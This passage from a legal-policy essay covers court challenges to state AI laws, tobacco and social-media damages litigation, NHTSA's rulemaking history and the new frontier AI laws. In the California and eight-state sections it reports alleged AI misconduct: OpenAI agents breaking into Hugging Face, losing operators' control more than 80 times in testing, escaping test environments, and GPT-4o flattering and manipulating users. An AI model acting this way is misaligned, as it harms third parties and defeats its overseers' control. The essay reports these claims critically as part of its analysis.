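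A broad win for xAI would reach well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that strict scrutiny could endanger the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the state, called xAI's chances "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences of a win could be severe. Some free-speech advocates also support the state, including Columbia University's Knight Institute, which usually litigates against governments. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its brief in the case, argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The institute also believes that a few companies' control over information about AI is itself a problem for public debate.

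### Three duties under the tests

Suppose a state law requires frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to a state agency within 72 hours, and change their models to prevent certain outputs.

Incident reporting is the easiest disclosure requirement to defend. A company tells an agency, not the public, what happened, when, and which model was involved. Employers already have to report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and nobody treats that as a serious free-speech problem. *X Corp.* shows that a law demanding opinions is not protected just because the reports go to an official, so the definition of an incident matters. Whether a model gave an intruder access to another company's network is a factual question, but requiring companies to report behavior that "undermines public trust" would invite a lawsuit because it calls for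 an opinion.

The safety plan requirement is more open to a free speech challenge than its modest reputation suggests. If the plan describes what the company does, such as which tests it runs and who can stop a release, it resembles a company's report on its own emissions. But the California, New York and Illinois laws also require developers to assess catastrophic risks. A company could argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe is speculative and contested, and that the state is forcing it to give an opinion, as California did with climate risk. The state can respond that each developer chooses its own thresholds and may write that it considers the danger remote. That is a decent argument, though companies could choose their own words under the climate-risk law too.

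If a court applied *Central Hudson* to the plan, the state would need evidence that publishing it helps. There is no study of AI plans comparable to the emissions studies. The state would do better to claim an interest in informing customers and the public, as the FDA did in 2020, than to claim that publication would reduce catastrophes. It could also lower the risk of a trade-secret claim by letting companies redact confidential details, which California's SB 53 allows and AB 2013 does not. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but the company would argue that a confidential filing with the state was enough.

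The duty to change outputs is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The state cannot rely on *Zauderer*, because it is not requiring companies to disclose facts about a product. It probably cannot rely on *Central Hudson* either, because a chatbot's answer to a question about history is no more an advertisement than a novel is, even if the customer pays for both. If the answers count as speech, a rule about their content has to pass strict scrutiny.

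Whether a rule on AI outputs survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on which outputs it covers. A rule that chatbots must give balanced answers about politics would almost certainly fail, since under *Moody v. NetChoice* a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. A rule against step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent also regulates content, but the state's interest is exceptionally strong, and a judge would probably uphold a narrow version. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which xAI says covers too much speech, falls somewhere between the two.

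A state can avoid much of this by regulating what a model does. It could require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft, or to make sure operators can shut the model down. Like the Massachusetts rule on keeping tobacco behind the counter, these duties apply whatever text the model produces.

### Is building a model a form of speech?

xAI told the Colorado court that it is. In *Moody* the Supreme Court treated a social network's main feed as expression, because the company picks and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer arguably does more than that. It selects the training data, decides which answers to reward, and often writes down the values it wants the model to show. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a published constitution, and if a legislature ordered the company to remove a passage about honesty, most people would recognise the order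 as censorship.

Developers have a stronger argument when they base it on readers' rights. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, so it may not matter whether a machine can speak or whether its maker intended a given sentence. A state that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would be controlling what millions of people can read, and a court should not uphold the ban just because software wrote the text.

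But every product, including a car, reflects its designers' choices, and the makers of dangerous products cannot escape safety law by calling the design expressive. An AI developer also does not choose each answer its model gives, and often cannot predict it. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands its moderation decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything itself. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave.

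Lower courts have been cautious. In May 2025 a Florida judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a companion chatbot's output was speech, but she let the developer assert its users' right to receive speech. In August 2026 *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) denied requests to block a California law restricting personalised feeds. Google, Meta and TikTok had failed to show that the law infringed their speech rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

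The reader's right to receive ideas seems likely to prevail eventually against laws aimed at ideas, because otherwise a legislature could edit the answers of a widely used reference tool. That right gives developers little protection from duties to test or secure a model, since those duties don't cut off anyone's access to ideas. Rules on harmful advice, such as how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager, fall between these two kinds of law, and judges could plausibly treat them as either product safety or control of speech.

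Some state laws require AI developers to publish or report mainly factual information about their own models. When a federal appeals court first rules on a free-speech challenge to one of these laws, there is about an 80% chance that it will leave most of the required disclosures enforceable. That ruling will probably come in xAI's appeal over California's AB 2013. The forecast would be wrong if the judges blocked most of that law's 12 required disclosure topics on free-speech grounds, and untested if they decided the case only on trade secrets or vagueness.

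## Damages suits: when litigation pushed safety rules forward

Companies brought most of the lawsuits described so far, usually to stop a rule. People hurt by a product also sue, as do governments that pay for their treatment. Such suits against the cigarette companies ended tobacco billboards across the United States, which Congress had never done. But the billboards came down only in 1999, 45 years after the first smokers sued.

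### Forty years of defence wins

The first wave of tobacco suits followed experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice skin tumours. Smokers argued that companies had sold them a dangerous product with false assurances, and the companies replied that nobody could have known of the danger. In one Florida case, a jury found that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer but still ruled for the American Tobacco Company, because the company could not have foreseen the danger.

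The second wave of smokers' suits began in 1983 and included Rose Cipollone's case. By then, every cigarette pack had carried a warning for 17 years. Companies now told juries that the dangers of smoking were common knowledge and that smokers had chosen to take the risk, while still insisting in public that those dangers were unproven.

Tobacco companies refused to settle, so each plaintiff's lawyers had to pay for years of motions and appeals. In 1988 a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds explained in a memo that the company won by making the other side spend all its money. Smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994. Two won in court, but appeals courts reversed both verdicts.

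### How Minnesota got the documents

In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco and a critic of the tobacco industry, received a box of about 4,000 pages. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied them. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A few weeks before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

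Mississippi sued the same month. Its attorney general, Mike Moore, wanted the companies to repay what the state had spent treating poor smokers. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not work against this claim because the state had made no such choice. More than 40 states eventually sued.

Minnesota's suit, filed that August together with the health insurer Blue Cross, is the best example of a damages claim turning into regulation. The plaintiffs first had to survive a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. Minnesota relied heavily on its laws against deceiving consumers, so it did not have to prove why any particular person had smoked.

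Once the case survived dismissal, it could move to discovery, in which a judge could punish the companies for withholding records. They produced more than 30 million pages but withheld many others, claiming they contained confidential advice from their lawyers. The judge ruled that lawyers' advice loses that protection if a client uses it to further a fraud. On 6 April 1998 the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and about 39,000 more documents came out.

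By then the companies risked a large verdict in Minnesota and similar trials in other states, which could use the same documents. They settled on 8 May, as the jury was about to start deliberating, and agreed to pay the state about $6 billion, accept limits on marketing and keep the documents open to the public.

Companies in this position often start to prefer rules, because a settlement or a statute can limit what they owe. In June 1997 the cigarette companies offered the states $368.5 billion over 25 years and agreed to let the FDA regulate them. In return, they wanted Congress to restrict future lawsuits, partly by banning class actions. Senators wrote a bill that raised the payments and dropped much of the legal protection. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed in June 1998.

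Private citizens' suits also won concessions. In 1991 Janet Mangini, a San Francisco lawyer, sued R. J. Reynolds over Joe Camel, a cartoon camel that appealed to children. She sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The state's supreme court let her case go ahead in 1994. In 1997 the company retired the camel, paid $10 million and released documents about its marketing to young people.

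### What the states sold in 1998

Four states had already settled separately for a total of about $40 billion when the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies on 23 November 1998. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that for as long as they sell cigarettes. They gave up billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, cartoons and branded merchandise, closed the industry's lobbying and research bodies, and agreed to post online the documents they had disclosed.

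The states gave up their claims for the past and future cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers could still sue.

The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once, so smokers paid much of the bill. The increase probably did more for public health than the advertising limits, because teenagers are especially sensitive to price. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the states put only 3.5% of their settlement money into tobacco control between 2000 and 2005.

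Because the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, the states also gained a financial interest in the industry's health. In 2003 Philip Morris lost a case over light cigarettes in Illinois and had to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. Attorneys general from more than 30 states backed the company's request for a smaller bond because they feared their states would lose the payments.

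### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with the Mafia in mind. After hearing nine months of evidence, Judge Gladys Kessler issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages in August 2006. She found that the companies had conspired for 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, about addiction and about light cigarettes. Unlike the settlement, the judgment contained findings proven at trial.

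The remedy was modest compared with the findings. The racketeering act lets a judge prevent future violations, and appeals judges had ruled in 2005 that this power did not extend to taking $280 billion in past profits. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar" on packs and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements.

The companies spent the next 11 years contesting the wording, partly on free-speech grounds. Appeals judges removed a line saying that the companies had deliberately deceived the public, because it described past conduct and did nothing to prevent future fraud. The first statements appeared in newspapers and on television on 26 November 2017, and signs in shops followed in 2023.

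### Where the mechanism fails

Discovery does little for the public if a settlement hides the evidence. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet slipped out of position while she was driving. An engineer working for her parents found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number. The company settled with the family confidentially in September 2013 and began recalling cars five months later. It eventually accepted that the switches had killed 124 people.

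A settlement also leaves the next plaintiff without findings to rely on. In 2006 Florida's supreme court threw out a $145 billion award to a class of smokers but let each of them use the jury's findings about the companies' conduct. Thousands of individual suits followed. If the companies had settled, each smoker would have had to prove that conduct from scratch.

Bankruptcy is a bigger problem, since a company can owe far more than it has. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, because of the claims it expected. The trust that took over those claims began paying in 1988 and within a few years had cut payments to a tenth of each claim's value.

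Settlements can also protect the companies that sign them. After the 1998 tobacco settlement, the four big cigarette makers worried that small rivals, which owed the states nothing, would undercut them. Under the settlement, a state could lose some of its money if the big companies lost market share and the state had not enforced a law making those rivals pay into escrow. Small manufacturers challenged the arrangement under antitrust law and mostly lost.

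### Social media as the new model

Plaintiffs have used this method against social media companies, and it has worked much faster than it did against tobacco. On 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The Los Angeles award was only $6 million. The trial judge refused to void it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and the companies appealed in July (KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

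The legal theory matters more than the size of the award. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff therefore sued over the design features that kept her using the platforms, not over the posts. If the verdict survives appeal, it will be easier to sue over software design in general.

In August, Meta went to trial in Oakland against four states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company settled after little more than a week, without admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. An outside auditor can inspect Meta's internal data, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding and the states will probably have to keep its reports confidential. Individuals and school districts can still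 sue.

*Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Meta guaranteed $12.1 billion and will pay another $5.3 billion only if rivals sign on. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) finds no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The 1998 tobacco agreement comes close, but it cut a state's money if the state went easy on the cigarette companies' rivals, while Meta offers more money if the states succeed against its rivals.

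Keller also objects that officials can use a settlement to get restrictions that the First Amendment would stop them from enacting, and that users have no chance to contest them. The tobacco litigation supports this too. The companies gave up billboards nationwide in a 1998 settlement, and three years later the Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools. A settlement may be the safest legal route for a state that wants to change how a chatbot talks.

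A promise to change a product's design is harder to police than a ban on billboards. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, considers cigarettes a poor comparison, partly because Meta's algorithms keep changing. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, complained that the agreement lets Meta define harm (ABC News, *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough*, 2026).

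### The suits against AI companies

Almost everything in the AI cases is still an allegation.

| Suit | Legal theory | Relief sought | Closest tobacco case | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families v. Character.AI | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Damages | Rose Cipollone, 1983 | Settled January 2026, no findings |
| Families and users v. OpenAI | Same | Damages, product changes | Rose Cipollone, 1983 | 33 coordinated suits pending |
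| Eight states v. OpenAI | Deceiving consumers and treating them unfairly | Penalties, data deletion, limits on testing | Minnesota, 1994 | Filed 14 October 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Penalties, order to end the danger | Mississippi, 1994 | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair competition | Freeze on new models | Joe Camel, 1991 | Filed 12 November 2026 |

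#### Deaths and injuries

Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose family settled in January, had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of his mother's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She was ruling on the law and made no finding that the app had caused his death.

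No jury will now decide that question. The settlement terms are secret, which White & Case took as a sign that both sides preferred to settle privately. The suits still had some effect before they ended. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, and Setzer's mother backed the California law that now requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide.

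In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls a month later. In its response to the suit, it argued that Raine had misused the product in breach of its terms, much as cigarette companies blamed smokers. Juries may find that argument less convincing when the user was a child.

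Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. By 1 December 2026, San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury verdict against a chatbot maker over a user's death has surfaced.

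These families have an advantage that smokers lacked, because they often have a complete record of what the chatbot wrote. Section 230 may also give developers less protection than it gives social networks, since the chatbot's words do not come from another user. The families don't know the company's side, such as what its testers found and who decided to release the model anyway, but they would learn it through discovery.

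The claims are also spreading to people who never used the product. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known of his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The nearest tobacco case is the class action by flight attendants exposed to secondhand smoke. The tobacco companies settled in 1997, paying $300 million for medical research and nothing directly to the attendants. OpenAI's position is stronger than the tobacco companies' was, because the gunman himself decided to kill.

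#### Eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan thinks the attorneys general filed separately so that local juries would hear each case.

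The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, as Minnesota did. Arizona, whose claims are typical, alleges that OpenAI lied about safety and human oversight, hid design tricks that make users dependent, sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, gave unlicensed medical and legal advice, and concealed that its models had escaped from test environments. A state can win on most of these claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Arkansas has added claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

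Some of the states' demands go well beyond child safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they include restrictions on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would find this condition very hard to supervise, because researchers do not agree on how to show alignment. The demand may be mostly a bargaining position, as extreme demands were in the tobacco talks.

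OpenAI points to its existing protections for teenagers. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Cigarette companies also wanted industry-wide rules in 1998, as did Meta in August.

#### California

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI does not dispute that the break-in happened, but who is to blame is contested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public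 about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or a river, and the government can ask a judge to order whoever is responsible to end it. Mississippi included a nuisance claim in its tobacco suit but settled before a jury could decide it. Courts have since disagreed about the theory. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to require former lead paint manufacturers to pay to clean up old houses, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to a company's sales of opioid painkillers.

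California's claim against OpenAI is stronger than most of these, if the facts hold up, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, whereas lead paint and opioids did their damage after companies had sold them. A California statute also stops developers from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The state's weakest point may be the remedy, since an order that OpenAI "test safely" would leave the parties fighting over the details for years.

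Discovery could matter more than the penalties. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to produce the rest, as in Minnesota. If the state wins access to those 80 incident reports and publishes them, it will have done much of what an incident-reporting law is meant to do.

#### The nonprofits

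Four nonprofits want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Much of their evidence comes from warnings by the companies' own executives. The nonprofits call several practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

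The nonprofits rely on the same statute that Mangini used against Joe Camel, but voters narrowed it in 2004. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend resources responding to the practice, so the nonprofits may meet it.

Winning on the merits looks much harder. No statute expressly forbids building a more capable model, so the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that other laws already do, or that the practice is unfair enough to stop. Mangini asked one company to drop a cartoon, but this suit would ask a judge to freeze an industry, and the judge would probably say that the decision belongs to legislators. The plaintiffs could still get internal documents from five rival developers if the case reaches discovery.

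### Can liability replace rules?

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the trade-off in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more than officials about their own risks, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to avoid them. It also doesn't depend on rules that may be obsolete in a year. This is a serious argument for using liability with AI, where developers know far more than any regulator and the technology changes every few months.

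But Shavell also found that liability fails when a company could not pay for all the harm it causes, or might never be sued. Both problems apply to catastrophic AI risk. Suppose again that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million Americans. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $60 million on a precaution worth $1 billion to everybody else. Even that liability assumes that someone could trace the attack to the developer's model.

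*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to hold developers liable for risking catastrophes too large for them to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer had run such a risk, and legislators would require developers to carry insurance. The company would then pay for the danger while it was still solvent. The idea is clever and fits cases like the Hugging Face break-in. But a jury would have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe that did not happen, which is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using guessed probabilities in regulation.

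The tobacco record weakens the case for relying on liability alone. Smokers had a good claim and enormous damages but got nothing for 40 years, while smoking killed hundreds of thousands of Americans every year. The case for liability as a supplement to regulation is much stronger. The Minnesota suit produced evidence that no agency had been able to get, and it helped build support for the 2009 tobacco act. Disclosure laws and damages suits also help each other. If an AI developer has to publish a safety plan, a plaintiff can show that the company ignored it.

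Every state suit against the big cigarette companies that reached discovery ended in a settlement, and 48 states have settled with Meta. New Mexico took Meta to a verdict instead, and Florida is still fighting the company. If at least one of the eight states' suits against OpenAI survives a motion to dismiss, there is about a 75% chance that OpenAI will settle with at least five of the eight by the end of 2029 on terms that require changes to ChatGPT. Settlements for money alone would count against the forecast. The forecast would be untested if judges dismissed all eight suits or Congress blocked them first.

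## Adaptation: how regulators changed to avoid lawsuits

By the mid-1980s NHTSA, the car safety agency, had turned from writing rules to recalling defective cars, partly because of its losses in court. According to Mashaw and Harfst, when it returned to writing rules, it mostly required what manufacturers were already installing. Those rules were almost immune to legal challenge, but Mashaw and Harfst doubt that they saved many lives.

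### Truck brakes in the Ninth Circuit

NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978, including the Chrysler case on airbag test dummies and another on truck brakes.

A heavy truck that brakes hard can lock its wheels and skid. A NHTSA standard that took effect in 1975 required new trucks and buses with air brakes to stop from 60 miles an hour within a set distance, without locking their wheels or leaving a 12-foot lane. In practice, manufacturers could meet it only with antilock brakes, in which a small computer eases the brakes when a wheel begins to lock.

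PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, challenged the standard along with trucking groups. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978) the Ninth Circuit suspended the main requirements. Truck operators had reported antilock units that failed on the road, and the judges worried that a truck with a faulty unit could be more dangerous than one with none. They held that NHTSA needed better evidence from trucks in use before it could require the equipment.

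Mashaw and Harfst object that demands like this make technology forcing almost impossible, because hardly anybody installs new equipment until a rule requires it, and companies can sue before the rule takes effect. Their criticism is good in general but fits the truck case poorly, since the brakes had been on the road for three years when the court ruled, and much of the experience with them was bad. A trial on a few thousand trucks, like the airbag demonstration William Coleman planned, might have served NHTSA better.

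NHTSA did not require antilock brakes on heavy trucks again until 1995. By 1978, lawyers and cost-benefit analysts had taken control of drafting the agency's rules, and the engineer who had led rulemaking ended up at a research facility in East Liberty, Ohio.

### Recalls instead of rules

Judges were much more favorable to recalls. In several cases in the 1970s, they let NHTSA prove a defect by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. The agency did not have to explain the failure or identify any accidents, and manufacturers soon stopped contesting its findings. They recalled 162 million vehicles and pieces of equipment in NHTSA's first 20 years and 641 million in the next 30.

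The safety benefit of recalls is doubtful. A 2008 survey for Congress traced only 2.4% of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and poor maintenance explained some of those. Mashaw and Harfst cite a study in which a recall cut accidents in the affected model by about 10%, but they found no solid evidence that the benefits of recalls come close to the costs.

Meanwhile, NHTSA issued few significant rules between 1987 and 2002. Of the 43 standards that applied to cars and light trucks in 2002, the agency could link only ten to lives saved, and standards from the early 1970s or earlier accounted for nearly all of those lives.

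Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this history before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He accepted that NHTSA's output fell, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade to 19 a year in its second. But he argued that the agency still issued a substantial body of rules, that recalls did not increase after its defeats, and that courts had not struck down an unusual number of its standards. Mashaw and Harfst answer that most of the later documents had no practical effect on the road, and they seem right about that.

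### Electronic stability control

Rulemaking revived after 2002, mostly because Congress ordered particular rules. The rule with the largest claimed benefits covered electronic stability control, a computer that brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Congress ordered the rule in 2005, and NHTSA proposed it in September 2006 and finished it seven months later.

Manufacturers had already fitted the device to 29% of vehicles in the 2006 model year and planned to reach 71% by 2011. NHTSA required it in 55% of vehicles in 2009, 75% in 2010, 95% in 2011 and every light vehicle after that, with a few exceptions. The agency took its definition of the device from the industry's engineering society and based its test on systems already on sale, 98% of which passed. The average cost was $58 a vehicle.

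Manufacturers had little reason to sue over the stability control rule. Its deadlines matched the industry's normal production cycle, and a company would have had to persuade judges that a device it was already selling was impracticable. Ford had announced that it would fit stability control to every vehicle it sold. A company that refused to install it also risked damages suits from people injured in cars without it.

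NHTSA estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had it, and attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the rule. The second estimate assumes that, without the rule, manufacturers would never have installed it in more than 71% of new vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst extended the earlier trend and concluded that the industry would have reached 100% on its own between 2012 and 2015.

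Their dates allow a rough estimate of how many lives the rule saved. Fitting the device to one full model year saves about as many lives, over those vehicles' lifetimes, as the device saves in a single year when every vehicle has it. If manufacturers would have reached 100% in 2012 without the rule, it mainly raised the share of 2011 vehicles with the device from 71% to 95%. On NHTSA's forecast, that extra 24% of a model year would save about 1,300 to 2,300 lives. If manufacturers would have climbed steadily to 100% in 2015, the rule added about two-thirds of a model year, or 3,600 to 6,500 lives.

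These are one-time totals, while NHTSA's figure is annual, so the agency claimed far too much. Still, Mashaw and Harfst go too far in calling such rules "illusory". This one may have saved several thousand people, and no carmaker fought it. It also brought the device to cheap cars, which usually get new safety equipment last.

### How many lives the rules saved

In 2015 NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,500 lives since 1960, about 60% of them through seat belts and airbags. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that safety standards deserve much of the credit, partly because manufacturers had already put 14 of the 18 main car technologies in at least half of new cars by the time the relevant standard took effect.

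Driving also became safer for reasons other than safety equipment. Vehicle occupant deaths fell from 4.57 for every 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002. NHTSA estimated that the rate would have fallen to 2.18 without any of the safety technologies, because of safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency medicine. By that estimate, these other changes produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

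That share understates how useful the technologies are. In 2012 the rate was 0.82, and NHTSA estimated it would have been 1.96 without them, so they prevented more than half of the deaths that would otherwise have happened that year.

The timing argument also has a weakness. A manufacturer may install something early because it expects a rule, so the rule deserves some credit for cars built before it. Nobody can check this properly because NHTSA treats the production plans manufacturers give it as trade secrets, and it would not release the old ones to Mashaw and Harfst. They also concede that buyers might never have learned to value airbags if NHTSA had not kept pressing for them.

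### Automatic emergency braking

In 2016, NHTSA tried an even gentler method for automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver does not react. Instead of proposing a rule, NHTSA worked with a research institute funded by insurers to persuade 20 manufacturers, which sold about 99% of new cars in the United States, to promise to make the system standard equipment by September 2022. NHTSA said this would be three years faster than a rule.

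Nobody could enforce the promise, but all 20 manufacturers kept it, putting the system in at least 95% of the light vehicles they built in the year after the deadline. The promise was modest, however. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 miles an hour in a test at 12 or 25 miles an hour, and the tests did not involve pedestrians.

In 2021 Congress ordered a binding standard, and NHTSA issued it in April 2024. By September 2029 new cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and start braking at up to 90 when a collision with another vehicle is imminent (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. Few cars on sale could pass every test, so the agency was again forcing manufacturers to improve their technology.

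Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, but in November 2024 the agency left it largely unchanged. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in the D.C. Circuit on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), praised the technology and pointed to the industry's voluntary commitment.

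In February the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency had found that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in poor light. It also asked for comments on whether the core requirements are practicable, so the final rule could have weaker requirements as well as a later deadline.

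*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary. By NHTSA's own estimate, two more years of delay would lead to about 720 more deaths.

The dispute over the braking standard fits Mashaw and Harfst's theory well. In the 30 years to 2015, no major carmaker or its trade association challenged a NHTSA rule in court. The industry sued once the agency required much more than current cars could do. No judge has ruled on the standard, but carmakers may still get their delay because the officials now defending it share some of their doubts. Colorado's AI act was also delayed without a court ruling.

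### Frontier laws that follow company practice

California's legislators made a similar retreat in a single year, under pressure from a governor instead of a court. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, to hire auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

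New York followed the same path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a text closer to SB 53. Illinois then copied both states' laws and added audits. The three laws are so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

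Leading developers were already doing a good deal of what these laws require:

| Duty | Earlier practice | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic and OpenAI from 2023, Google DeepMind from 2024, Meta and xAI from 2025 | Penalties |
| Publish a report on each new model | Usual, with lapses | A deadline: at or before release |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Occasional voluntary disclosure | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
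| Protect employees who report violations | Varied by company | Legal protection, and an anonymous internal channel in California and Illinois |
| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois only) | Outside tests of some models, but no yearly audit of compliance | A new duty from 2028 |

Legislators closely followed industry practice on model reports. Developers call these documents system cards or model cards, and they describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can meet the Illinois disclosure duty by putting the required facts in its system card. NHTSA similarly took its definition of stability control from the industry's engineers.

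No known suit challenges any of the three laws. xAI did sue over California's training-data law, AB 2013, which covers a subject most developers had stopped giving details about by 2023. Companies seem much more willing to fight a duty that changes what they do.

### What the laws add

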